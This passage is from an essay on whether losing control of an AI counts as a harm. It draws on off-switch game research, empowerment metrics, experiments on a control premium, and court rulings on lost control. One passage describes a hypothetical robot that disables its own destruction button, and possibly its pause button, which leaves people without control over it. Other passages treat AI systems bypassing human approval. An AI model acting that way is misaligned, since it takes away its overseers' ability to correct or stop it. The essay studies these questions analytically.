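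But the size of the loss depends entirely on possible results. If a bad AI were worth 4, the same as manual running, the power to stop it would be worth nothing. The 5.4 includes nothing for the city's ability to govern itself. A defender of the consequence view can therefore accept every figure above and say that 5.4 measures how dangerous the city's position is, not how much harm the city has suffered. They can also adapt Rowe's argument that risk is not a harm by pointing out that someone who knew the AI would stay good would see no value in the stop command. The two views disagree mainly about whether to count the loss when the option disappears or only if damage follows.

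The option-value view also finds losses where there is no danger at all. Suppose the AI is certain to supply water worth 10 a year, but there is an even chance that chemists will invent a treatment worth 16, which the AI will never adopt. A city that can switch to the new treatment can expect 13, while one that can't will get 10. The city has lost 3 without facing any damage, so the risk-harm view finds nothing wrong. (Oberdiek's trap on the path also removes an option, but it does so by creating a danger.)

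### Which options count

In these examples, people know what they want but are unsure of the facts. People can also be unsure what they will want later. The economist David Kreps showed in 1979 that someone who prefers larger menus, and meets a few consistency conditions, behaves as if unsure of their own future tastes. They value a menu by how much they expect to like the best item on it once they know what they feel like eating. On this account, the power to soften the water is worth something only to residents who might one day want softer water.

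Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu asked in 1990 how much freedom a set of options gives, leaving aside what each option is worth. They considered three conditions: that all sets with only one option give the same freedom, because none offers a choice; that having two options gives more freedom than having just one of them; and that adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which gives more freedom. Together, these imply that we should measure freedom by counting options.

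Measuring freedom by counting options has some odd results. A second off switch next to the first would add as much freedom as the power to draw less water from a river. Amartya Sen objected that, on this measure, three dreadful options would give as much freedom as three excellent ones.

The political philosopher Ian Carter defends a more moderate position in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He argues that freedom has non-specific value, meaning that being free is valuable beyond the value of the particular things one is free to do. Similarly, people can be glad of an extra hundred pounds without having anything in mind to buy. Freedom may have this value partly because nobody can predict which freedoms will prove useful, but Carter also considers whether freedom could be valuable in itself.

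These accounts differ on the AI that always picks the bench colour the residents would have chosen. On Kreps's account, residents who were certain to want green benches lost nothing. If we measure freedom by counting options, they lost a lot, because their options fell from every colour in the paint shop to one. On Carter's account they are less free, and this may matter even if no particular colour does.

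Carter's position is closer than Kreps's to the claim that control matters in itself. But having many options isn't the same as governing oneself. A dictator who opens the borders and fills the shops gives people more options without giving them any say in government. An AI that nobody can stop might do the same, and if we measured freedom by counting options, its subjects would be freer than before.

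### The off-switch game

AI researchers have used similar mathematics to work out when a machine would let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the best-known early model, describes a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, where U may be negative, and switching off is worth 0.

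A rational human allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting is therefore never worse for the robot than acting at once or switching itself off, and it is better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot's gain from waiting is the smaller of the average benefit from good actions and the average loss from bad ones, each weighted by its probability.

The water-supply figures fit this formula. Compared with running the supply manually, using the AI is worth +6 with probability 0.9 and −54 with probability 0.1. Multiplied by their probabilities, the gain and the loss are each 5.4, so a robot in the AI's position would gain 5.4 by leaving the decision to the operators. This matches the value of the stop command because the robot's gain is a quasi-option value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the theorem that information never has a negative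 expected value.

The gain from letting a human switch the robot off shrinks to nothing as the robot becomes certain what the human wants, and it can become negative if the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain what the human wants. Making the robot as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve the problem, because the robot would then be of little use.

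This game can't show whether control is valuable in itself, because its payoffs give control no value of its own. An action is worth the same to the human whether she approved it or the robot went ahead without asking. In the game, she needs the switch only because she knows something about her own preferences that the robot doesn't.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) consider cases where the AI knows things the human doesn't. In their main example, an AI assistant has code for deleting some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. Running old code on the new system does little damage, but running new code on the old system crashes the computer. If the assistant always asks first, the average payoff is 1.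 If it runs old code immediately and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75.

Even a perfectly rational human can do better with an AI that sometimes bypasses her. Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI which knows everything the human knows never needs to defer to her. Giving the human more information doesn't always help, and sometimes it means the AI defers less often under the best policy. If control matters only for its results, people should accept these conclusions. Someone who thinks people have a right to decide about their own files could accept the mathematics and still object.

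The power to stop a machine can also be worthless when the person who holds it lacks the right information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which an AI chooses whether to act or ask, and a human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf when its sensors detect a partly collapsed bracket. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance of danger. She values a safe retrieval at 430 and a dangerous one at −840, so she expects a gain of 49 and would tell the robot to go ahead.

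Asking the human would lower the result by 100 and wouldn't change her answer, so the robot carries out the dangerous retrieval without asking. If both of them understood that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, she would stop it. The average result would then be 96 better than if the robot never asked. Her authority to stop the robot is the same in both cases, but it has value only when she can learn something from a request for approval.

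### From empowerment to human power

The off-switch game measures the value of control over one decision. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed a broader measure of control, called empowerment. It is the amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry into the future state of the world. Someone who can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable states has three bits of empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes two agents in separate locked rooms, one of whom has a key. The agent with the key has more empowerment, even if it never leaves its room.

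Empowerment appeals to designers because a machine can increase it without guessing what anyone wants. But it has the same weakness as counting options. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two robots that serve a person with four possible goals and three moves. One robot blocks every goal but gives the person a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. The other disables the board and lets the person reach whichever goal they choose. The first robot scores 9 bits of empowerment and the second about 3.7.

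In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) define agency as the future availability of goals that promote wellbeing. They measure it by adding up the value of each goal, taking into account how well the person can achieve it. They argue that an AI which only tries to satisfy people's intentions may change those intentions, since simpler wishes are easier to satisfy. They therefore think the AI should assess its effect on agency separately.

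Mitelut and colleagues also want to prevent a large gain in one goal from justifying the complete loss of another. They propose a penalty factor that multiplies the remaining value of any goal whose value has shrunk. However, a goal that is out of reach has a remaining value of zero, so multiplying it by the penalty changes nothing. As written, the formula gives no extra weight to the complete losses it was meant to prevent.

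*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) measures a person's power by the goals they could reach, whether or not they have those goals now. It estimates the probability that the person would reach each possible goal if they tried, squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the base-2 logarithm. A person who could reach any one of eight goals for certain has three bits of power. Squaring gives more weight to reliability, so a choice between two certain outcomes counts for more than a choice between two coin tosses.

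When every goal is either certain or impossible, Heitzig and Potham's measure is the logarithm of Pattanaik and Xu's count. Suppose the city's operators could once choose hard or soft water, and a high or low draw from the river, which gave them four combinations, or two bits of power. An unstoppable system leaves them one combination, or zero bits. The measure therefore falls even if the water never changes and nobody wants it to. But Heitzig and Potham's reason for counting so many goals is closer to Kreps's, since they argue that people's goals change and that a machine can't identify them reliably.

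The measure also limits how far a gain for one person can make up for another's loss. In the 2025 version, if two people each start with at least one bit of power (a choice between two options), no gain to one can compensate for taking away the other's last bit. This protection weakens as more people gain. By the same formula, if three people each have one bit, taking away one person's bit counts as an improvement when the other two each rise above two bits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) includes a setting that designers can raise to protect the weakest against larger groups.

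Heitzig and Potham also work out that a robot trying to increase human power would sometimes ask for confirmation before an irreversible action, because the order might be a mistake and acting would end the person's chance to reconsider. If people made mistakes 10% of the time and were patient, one order and one confirmation would be enough for the robot to act. In a small simulated test in 2025, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move aside so a person could pass, without knowing where the person wanted to go.

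The same robot would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. If it thought that even a pause would deprive them of too much help, it might disable the pause button too. So people's measured power can rise while they lose control of the machine. Someone who accepts Chin and colleagues' definition of control, which concerns goals and not machines, may not find this troubling. Republicans would be troubled, because the robot decides how much power people may have over it.

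Defenders of self-determination could try adding self-government to the list of possible goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow goals that concern how events unfold as well as how they end, such as never entering a certain room. "The council sets the hardness of the water" could be another. But self-government would then be one goal among thousands, and a machine could make up for its loss by making enough other goals reachable.

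*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, measures what it calls situational disempowerment by outcomes rather than capacities, especially whether people stay true to their own values. People can therefore be disempowered without losing any abilities, and losing a skill does not necessarily disempower them. The residents who never wanted their water managed differently would probably not count as disempowered, although Heitzig and Potham's measure records a loss for them.

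### Humanity's potential

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which consists of the possible futures still open to us. Extinction would destroy that potential, and so would a grim world order that nobody could ever escape. The catastrophe would happen when the good futures became unreachable, possibly long before people's lives got worse.

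Ord leaves open exactly how to value a set of possible futures, but mentions two approaches. One uses the value of the best future still within reach, and the other uses the value we could expect if we followed the best possible policy. They give different answers for the water supply. After the stop command fails, the best possible result is still 10, so on the first approach the city has lost no potential. On the second, the highest expected value falls from 9.4 to 4, so the city has lost more than half its potential.

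Ord's definition supports the option-value view more than the self-determination view. If AI systems that nobody could stop were certain to bring about the best future open to humanity, people would have lost control permanently. On Ord's definition, this would not be an existential catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, so to meet that definition they need to show that it would put much better futures out of reach. They could argue that self-government is part of what makes a future good, but that doesn't follow from the definition.

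## Experiments and surveys on whether people value control for its own sake

Philosophers can stipulate that two cities differ only in who governs them. Economists have tried to create a similar comparison in the laboratory, using real money. If someone gives up part of her expected earnings to make a decision herself, even though she doesn't expect to decide any better, she seems to be paying for control itself.

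### Paying to decide

People often make decisions themselves because they trust their own judgement, so a refusal to delegate is weak evidence that they value control for its own sake. A woman who never lets her husband drive may enjoy being in charge, or she may think he drives badly.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated these motives by finding the point at which people were indifferent between keeping a decision and handing it over. One participant could choose a project and decide how much to spend to raise its chance of success, or leave both choices to a second participant, whose earnings also depended on the project. She named the lowest chance of success at which she would let him decide. The handover went ahead only if the chance he chose met that minimum, so she didn't have to guess what he would do.

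At exactly her minimum, keeping the decision and handing it over must have been equally attractive to her. Each option amounted to a gamble with known chances and payoffs. Later in the experiment, she valued the same two gambles with no decision attached, by stating the sure sum she would accept in place of each. Someone who cared only about the payoffs would have valued them equally. On average, people valued the gamble from handing over the decision about 17% more, so they had demanded better odds before they would give up the decision.

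In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) had participants choose whether their payment would depend on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Participants first estimated how likely they and their partner were to answer correctly. Based on these estimates, betting on themselves would have maximized their expected earnings in 56.4% of the choices, but they did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

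In another version of the paper, Owens and colleagues (2012) report a smaller gap among 108 participants (59.9% against 56.3%) but give more detail about individuals. When the two chances differed by more than 20 percentage points, people almost always took the better bet. On a cautious count, 45 of the 69 people whose choices followed a consistent rule paid nothing for control, 18 paid to keep it and six paid to avoid it. So a minority accounts for most of the average premium, although many of those who paid nothing still bet on themselves when the chances were equal.

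The premium might partly reflect a dislike of unknown odds, since people know less about a partner's abilities than about their own. To test this, Owens and colleagues told some participants how their partner had scored on an earlier quiz and how many people had got the question right. In this group, the premium measured across all choices almost disappeared, but the average premium per person did not fall. Owens and colleagues conclude that the taste for control is separate from the dislike of unknown odds. This may be right, but only the per-person average supports it.

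The method may also understate the premium. To reward accurate estimates, the experimenters sometimes paid people for a correct answer and sometimes gave them a random draw. A higher estimate made payment for their own answer more likely, so people who like control had a reason to exaggerate. In another experiment, designed to measure this effect, people reported chances 18% higher than they believed so that their payment would depend on themselves.

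These people may not have been paying for the kind of control that matters to republicans. In the quiz, the partner had no power over anyone and would answer the same questions whichever bet the participant chose. Later experiments in France and Japan compared three possible motives: independence from others, power over others and self-reliance. People in both countries again valued keeping control, but self-reliance was the only significant motive. If a dislike of domination explained the premium, independence should have mattered too. Still, these experiments are a weak test of that explanation, because a stranger who makes one choice in a laboratory has very little power over the participant.

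Groups may also value control differently from individuals, which matters because the self-determination view is largely about what a people or a city loses. In one experiment, teams that reached decisions smoothly placed much less intrinsic value on the right to decide than individuals did, and often no detectable value, while teams that quarrelled valued it very highly. A city council might therefore care most about keeping control of its water supply when its members can't agree how to run it.

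### Choosing between oneself and an AI

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 offer people an AI instead of a human partner. In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) asked participants how willing they were to delegate hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI and to a person. Participants delegated too little to either, even when they knew the AI or person performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI.

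This suggests that people who won't hand a decision to an AI are often reluctant to hand it to anyone. It is fairly good evidence that the premium persists with AI, although people who are told that an agent performs better may not believe it will do better this time. Bartling and colleagues avoided that problem by letting participants set the other person's minimum performance.

Other experiments find a similar preference but leave more room for other explanations. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people negotiating with several others tended to prefer an AI that advised them to one that negotiated for them, and this preference did not match how well the two performed. The paper calls this a control premium but describes the interpretation as post hoc. Some participants said they wanted to keep full control, while others said they didn't trust AI bots, which is a belief about the AI rather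 than a preference for control.

In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people played a cooking game with AI partners and earned a bonus for each dish they delivered. Most chose a partner whose behaviour they could set in advance. They also judged this partner more predictable and more effective, so they may have wanted control because they expected to deliver more dishes.

People seem more willing to delegate a decision when they can take it back. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) let participants competing in a market hand their pricing to an algorithm. Between 45% and 86% delegated, depending on the setting, and significantly more delegated when they could override the algorithm. This fits the option-value view well, because an override is useful if the algorithm sets a bad price. It also fits the self-determination view, because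 people who can override an algorithm are still in charge of it.

Some experiments found little sign that people value control for its own sake. TWI's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes a lottery experiment in which most people readily delegated from the start to an algorithm that picked whichever gamble had the highest average payoff. (TWI is an economics institute in Kreuzlingen, Switzerland.) Clearly fewer delegated to an algorithm that tried to choose what they would have chosen themselves, which is some evidence against the view that people mainly want machines to follow their wishes. Perhaps they found it easier to trust a simple rule that they could understand and would have been content to follow.

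People may even pay to give up control when a decision is unpleasant. In two experiments reported in *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), a total of 5,639 participants chose between charities. By default, $5 would buy a mosquito net for one child, but participants could switch to a $7 donation that provided vitamin A supplements for seven children. One in ten choices in the first experiment led to a real donation. Participants could also leave the choice to someone else, and they left it to an AI significantly more often than to another person.

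Hüholt and Szech found evidence that people delegated to the AI partly to shift responsibility. Participants also rated the AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate to it, as though they were looking for an excuse. Since control usually brings blame, people who will pay only a little for control may still value it, but value a clear conscience more.

*Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) covers three experiments with 841 people in financial and romantic settings. It treats delegation as a trade-off between control over a decision and a better outcome, and notes that researchers now dispute the idea that people avoid algorithms by default. Irlenbusch's *Human Trust in AI* (2026) reviews economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and finds neither general distrust of algorithms nor general deference to them. People sometimes underuse helpful AI, partly out of concern for their autonomy,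 but they also rely too much on systems that work badly. People probably place some extra value on control when dealing with AI too, but this preference is modest and can vanish or reverse.

Some people also want to do things themselves because they enjoy doing them. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people would hand to AI agents, calls this the "experiential value of human involvement". It is easy to mistake for wanting control. For example, a gardener may refuse a robot mower because she likes mowing, and not care whether the robot has an off switch. Enjoyment can't explain the quiz result, though, because participants took the quiz whichever way they bet.

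None of these experiments involved a full loss of control, since participants gave up only a few decisions, and only temporarily. Someone who would pay an extra 15% to make one decision might pay far more to avoid permanently losing the ability to make that kind of decision, or might get used to the loss within a month.

### A stop button that nobody pressed

Psychologists have studied how it feels to lack control. In the late 1960s, David Glass and Jerome Singer played loud, unpredictable bursts of noise to people working on simple tasks. They gave some participants a button that would stop the noise, but said they would prefer them not to press it. These participants did not press the button, so they heard the same noise as everyone else.

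Both groups soon adapted to the noise and worked about equally well while it lasted. But afterwards, in a quiet room, the people who had been given the button persisted longer with puzzles they didn't know were unsolvable and missed fewer errors when proofreading.

The experiments were small, but later researchers found similar after-effects. In a 1980 review, Sheldon Cohen concluded that these effects follow many kinds of unpredictable and uncontrollable stress, including electric shocks and crowding, and that giving people more control reduces them. In a 1981 review, Suzanne Thompson found that people who could control an unpleasant event tended to be less anxious beforehand, but that control did not reliably make the event hurt less.

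Believing they have control can lower people's stress even when the belief is false. In 1970, James Geer, Gerald Davison and Robert Gatchel gave students a series of six-second electric shocks and then halved the length of the shocks for everyone. They told half the students that reacting quickly had shortened the shocks. Those students sweated less, a sign of lower stress, although their reactions had no effect on the shocks.

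Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran the best-known study outside the laboratory, published in 1976, in a Connecticut nursing home. On one floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for their own lives, let them choose a plant to look after and asked which night they wanted to see a film. On another floor, the administrator told residents that the staff were responsible for them, and nurses watered their plants. Three weeks later, residents on the first floor were more active and said they were happier. After eighteen months, 7 of the 47 in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second.

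The widely discussed difference in death rates is weak evidence. Rodin and Langer first reported it as highly significant, then published a correction saying that it was only marginally so. With numbers this small, a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time even if the treatment did nothing. The researchers also assigned treatments by floor rather than by person, so one unusually kind nurse could have produced much of the effect. The residents who were given more choice also received encouragement and something to care for.

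In another 1976 study, Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit 40 residents of a retirement home. Some residents chose when the visits took place and how long they lasted, some were told in advance when to expect them, some had surprise visits and some had none. Residents who chose did better than those who had surprise visits or none, but no better than those who were told in advance. The benefit seems to have come from being able to predict the visits rather than from controlling them.

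Schulz and Barbara Hanusa later found that both groups that had benefited declined after the visits ended, while the others did not. Taking away a benefit may have left these residents worse off than if they had never had it. If that also applies to control over machines, operators who lose a stop command they have relied on for years may end up worse off than operators who never had one. But the residents lost their visitors as well as their say over the visits, so the study can't show which loss mattered.

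### Whether losing control is a psychological harm

These studies partly support Francesca Gomez's position, as Barrett and colleagues describe it, that losing control of an AI is a psychological harm in its own right. Feeling helpless can be bad for people even if what they fear never happens. A night-shift operator at a water plant who knows nothing she types will stop the pumps may be anxious and tired for months, even if the water stays clean.

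But people benefit from believing they have control, whether or not they do. Glass and Singer's participants would presumably have coped just as well with a button that wasn't connected to anything, since nobody pressed it. So if the city's stop command fails without the operators noticing, they lose control but suffer no psychological harm.

Conversely, a false rumour that the stop command has failed may cause the operators all the distress of losing control when they haven't lost any. On the psychological reading, only the rumour does harm, not the undetected fault. The city could then prevent the harm by keeping a real fault secret, or by fitting dummy stop buttons to machines that nobody can stop. Most people who worry about losing control would think both policies made things worse.

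A defender of the psychological reading could reply that the truth usually comes out, and that operators who learn they spent a year pressing a button that did nothing will be more upset than if they had known from the start. That may well be true, but the distress then comes from the discovery, and it counts as damage on the consequence view. The psychological reading is even harder to defend when control is lost passively, because people who give it up gradually may never notice that it has gone.

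### What people say they want

Surveys cover far more people than experiments, but they rarely separate how much people value control from how much they value its results. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries about replacing some of their national parliamentarians with an algorithm, and 51% of the Europeans were in favour. They answered before most people had used a chatbot, and many may have been judging their parliamentarians more than the algorithm. People who believe they have no influence over parliament also have little control to give up. To test whether people value self-government for its own sake, a poll would have to convince them that the algorithm would govern exactly as well as the politicians.

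A survey of 30,994 people in 35 countries, published in February 2026, asked about handing four social roles to AI. People were most willing to accept an AI as a companion, followed by a mental-health adviser, a children's teacher and a doctor. The low ranking of doctors fits the view that losing control is harmful only through its consequences, since medical mistakes can be fatal. But people may also think a doctor should be human for reasons unrelated to safety or control.

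Gagrčin and colleagues surveyed 2,889 people in six EU countries about the collection and use of their data. The more personal harm people perceived, the less they wanted individual control over their data. Gagrčin and colleagues suggest that these people had become resigned to losing their privacy. People who saw more harm to society, especially to democracy, wanted both more individual control and more regulation.

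The survey measured only attitudes, so it can't show that feeling harmed makes people give up. Some may have sensibly decided that another consent form wouldn't help. Either way, weak demand for control is poor evidence that people have lost nothing. People who live under an AI they can't stop might no longer ask for an off switch because they are content, or because they no longer expect anyone to listen.

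Offering people control can also make them less guarded. Irlenbusch describes a large field experiment in which consent forms that gave people more information and control led them to allow more use of their data. They may have agreed because they understood the consequences better, or because the forms reassured them, as a button that does nothing would.

### How users rate giving up their judgement

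Records of real conversations show what people do with AI, not just what they say about it. *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that might lead people to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that weren't really theirs, or act against their own values. For example, some users asked what to text a romantic partner, sent the answer word for word and came back for the next message.

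Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000. Milder cases were more frequent, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds.

The researchers then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of approving ratings than the average conversation. Some conversations showed signs that the risk had become real. Among these, users who had sent a message written by the AI and regretted it gave much lower ratings, and some wrote that "it wasn't me". Users who had come to believe something false still gave higher ratings than average.

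Users who regretted a message knew that something had gone wrong, but most users with false beliefs apparently didn't. Some of them had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators and were still pleased with the conversation. *Who's in Charge?* also considers a more charitable explanation of the high ratings, that people have a robust desire to defer. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, because they cover only conversations that users chose to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less obliging answer.

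People can therefore be satisfied even though they have lost something, and they can also pay for something that isn't worth having. The preference for control that Bartling and colleagues measured might be a habit. Keeping control of a decision usually brings better results in ordinary life, and people may keep doing it in a laboratory where it doesn't, much as some people avoid the number 13 without believing it is unlucky.

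Experiments on what people prefer can't show which theory of wellbeing is right. If wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, the 18 people who clearly paid for control in the quiz would each have lost something without it, and the 45 who paid nothing probably wouldn't have. If self-government is good for people whether or not they want it, all of them would lose something when a machine took it away, including the six who would have paid to be rid of it.

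## Court rulings on lost control and on risk without injury

When someone sues for compensation because they lost control of something but suffered no injury, a court has to award money or refuse it, so judges can't leave open what counts as harm. The closest precedents for AI concern personal data, medical treatment, imprisonment and exposure to danger.

### Control over personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to compensation for "material or non-material damage" caused by a violation of its rules. Recital 85, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the rules, gives examples of the damage a data breach can cause. It lists "loss of control over their personal data" first, before identity theft and financial loss.

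The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VI ZR 10/24* (2024), a judgment of Germany's highest civil court, explains that the EU's Court of Justice requires a breach, some damage and a causal link between them before a claimant can be awarded money, and that the money may only compensate, not punish or deter. European judges therefore have to distinguish the breach from the harm, so if they award money for lost control, they are treating it as a harm.

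In 2019, hackers broke into Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and personal data on millions of people appeared online. Many of them sued over their fear of misuse, as SCL's *CJEU rules that fear of a possible misuse of personal data* (2023) reports, and one claimant asked for 1,000 leva (about €510). In that claimant's case, C-340/21, the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that such fear can be non-material damage if the national court finds it well founded. The court also read recital 85 as covering loss of control over data, even if nobody had misused the data.

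A second Bulgarian case, C-200/23, addressed the question more directly. The country's commercial register had published a company's founding contract containing more of one partner's personal data than the law required, and the registration agency refused to remove it. A lower court awarded her 500 leva (about €255) for her worry and sense of powerlessness. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked whether a brief loss of control with no noticeable consequences was enough for compensation. The Court of Justice answered in October 2024 that it could be, provided she showed that she had "actually suffered such damage, however minimal", but she did not have to show any further tangible consequences.

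It isn't clear what this condition requires. Proving that she lost control is enough if that loss is itself the damage, but anything more she had to prove would seem to be a consequence of the loss. The Bulgarian court ordered the agency to delete the data but refused her any compensation, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Follow-up decisions*.

German judges took the more generous reading. Until September 2019, anyone who uploaded a phone number to Facebook could find the matching profile. This worked even if the user had hidden the number, unless they had also changed a separate search setting. Unknown people entered random numbers in bulk, and in April 2021 the data of about 533 million users appeared online. One of those users sued for at least €1,000. A court in Bonn awarded him €250, but an appeal court in Cologne gave him nothing. It found that lost control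 was not damage in itself and that he had described his anxiety in stock phrases.

The Bundesgerichtshof overturned most of that decision in November 2024. It held that even a brief loss of control over one's data can be non-material damage, without any misuse or other noticeable effect. A claimant only has to prove the loss of control, not any resulting fear. According to Taylor Wessing (2024), another law firm, the judges sent the case back to Cologne and indicated that about €100 in compensation would be appropriate.

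They also said that, to set such a figure, a court should consider how sensitive the data are, how many people could see them and for how long, and whether the claimant can regain control. If he can do so with reasonable effort, the cost, such as that of changing his phone number, can serve as a guide. The claimant can collect the money and keep his old number, so the court isn't reimbursing anything he has spent. This counts against treating the award as just the price of a repair, as a defender of the consequence view might. The method also gives no figure where control is gone for good, as it would be with an AI system that nobody could ever recall.

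Winning such an award can cost more than the award is worth. In another Facebook case, *4 U 480/24* (2024), the OLG Dresden, an appeal court, awarded the claimant €100 plus interest but ordered them to pay the costs of the appeal.

In its *Endurteil v. 27.06.2025* (2025), the OLG Nürnberg treated the question as settled and refused to wait for C-273/25, a case pending before the Court of Justice. The EU courts' rulings that year were less uniform. In January, the General Court awarded €400 to a German man because the European Commission's website had sent his IP address to Meta in the United States, leaving him uncertain about what would happen to it. In September, the Court of Justice considered the case of a job applicant whose salary demands a bank had sent to the wrong person. It ruled that fear or annoyance *caused by* a loss of control counts as damage if the applicant shows that he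 felt it and that it had negative consequences. On that wording, the damage is the feelings that the loss of control caused.

In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court had reached a different result from the German court. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users, alleging that Google had secretly tracked them in 2011 and 2012 by getting round a privacy setting in Apple's browser. He suggested damages of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. He argued that no one needed to prove financial loss or distress because every user had lost control of their data.

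The judges unanimously blocked the claim. The Data Protection Act 1998 gave compensation to anyone who suffered damage "by reason of" a breach, so Lord Leggatt reasoned that the damage had to be separate from the breach itself. Lloyd would also have had to show what Google did with each person's data, because someone it tracked for five minutes had not suffered the same loss as someone it tracked for months.

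But Lord Leggatt accepted that people can recover money for lost control if they sue for misuse of private information, which is a separate civil wrong. In 2015 the High Court awarded the BBC executive Alan Yentob £85,000 because journalists at the *Mirror* newspapers hacked his voicemail for years, although they published no stories about him. The award covered his distress as well as his loss of control.

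The British and German judges were also interpreting different texts. The 1998 Act predated the GDPR and had no equivalent of recital 85, so the different rulings are not evidence that British judges value control less. Under the newer law, the Court of Appeal ruled in August 2025 that police officers could pursue claims over pension statements posted to old addresses even if they couldn't show that anyone had opened the envelopes, but they had to show a well-founded fear of misuse.

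### Control over one's body and freedom

Karina Rees was severely visually impaired and asked to be sterilised because she feared she could not look after a child. The surgeon did the operation negligently, and in 1997 she gave birth to a healthy son. In *Rees v Darlington Memorial Hospital NHS Trust* (2003), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided by four votes to three that she could not recover the extra costs of raising him caused by her disability. Four years earlier, the court had ruled that a negligent doctor does not have to pay the cost of bringing up a healthy child.

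The majority instead awarded a fixed £15,000, in addition to compensation for the pregnancy and birth. Lord Bingham said the mother had lost the opportunity "to live her life in the way that she wished and planned". This resembles the self-determination view, since the award didn't depend on whether motherhood had made her life better or worse. But he also said the money was not compensatory and was meant to give "some measure of recognition of the wrong done". Lord Millett spoke instead of the loss of an important aspect of her personal autonomy. It is therefore unclear whether the judges who agreed on the sum meant it to compensate for a harm or to recognise a wrong.

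Lawyers later tried to extend the award. In 2007 William Ewan, aged 86, died after a heart-valve operation. Nobody had told him that the procedure was relatively new and still in clinical trials, and he would have refused it if he had known. His estate received about £15,600 in ordinary damages, and his daughter asked for another £50,000 because the doctors had violated his autonomy. The Court of Appeal refused in *Shaw v Kovac* (2017). Lord Justice Davis held that respect for autonomy is the reason doctors have to inform patients, so when they fail to, the violation of autonomy isn't a further loss to compensate. A separate award would also be hard to confine, since any badly informed patient could ask for one, including one whom the operation had cured.

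That last patient is in a similar position to the city with the unstoppable water supply, and Israel's Supreme Court has decided a similar case. In *Daaka v Carmel Hospital* (1999), a woman was in hospital for a leg operation. Staff had her sign a consent form for a shoulder biopsy when she was already sedated and on her way to surgery. She was left with a stiff shoulder, but the majority concluded that she would probably have agreed to the biopsy anyway, so the failure to ask her properly hadn't caused the stiffness. They still awarded her 15,000 shekels for the violation of her autonomy.

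Singapore's highest court considered the same kind of award in *ACB v Thomson Medical* (2017), where a fertility clinic had used a stranger's sperm instead of the husband's. The court rejected lost autonomy as a separate kind of damage, partly because people disagree too much about what autonomy is, and partly because almost any carelessness interferes with somebody's choices. But it awarded the mother 30% of the cost of raising the child for a more specific loss, which it called loss of genetic affinity.

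Imprisonment is an even clearer test, because courts have long protected physical liberty without requiring proof of damage. In *Lumba v Home Secretary* (2011), the British government had detained foreign nationals after their prison sentences under a secret policy that contradicted its published one. The Supreme Court held that this was false imprisonment, but awarded the men £1 each because officials could and would have lawfully detained them for the same period under the published policy.

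A counterfactual account of harm gives the same answer, since the men would have been in the same cells either way. Three of the nine judges would have awarded more than a nominal sum to mark how serious the violation was. The majority declined, and thought the fixed award in *Rees* did not support a general power to make such awards.

### Risk without injury

For about twenty years, British courts awarded a few thousand pounds to workers who had pleural plaques, which are patches of thickened tissue on the membrane around the lungs. Plaques almost never cause symptoms and don't turn into anything worse. But they show that someone has inhaled asbestos, which can cause fatal cancer decades later, and people who learn they have plaques are often frightened.

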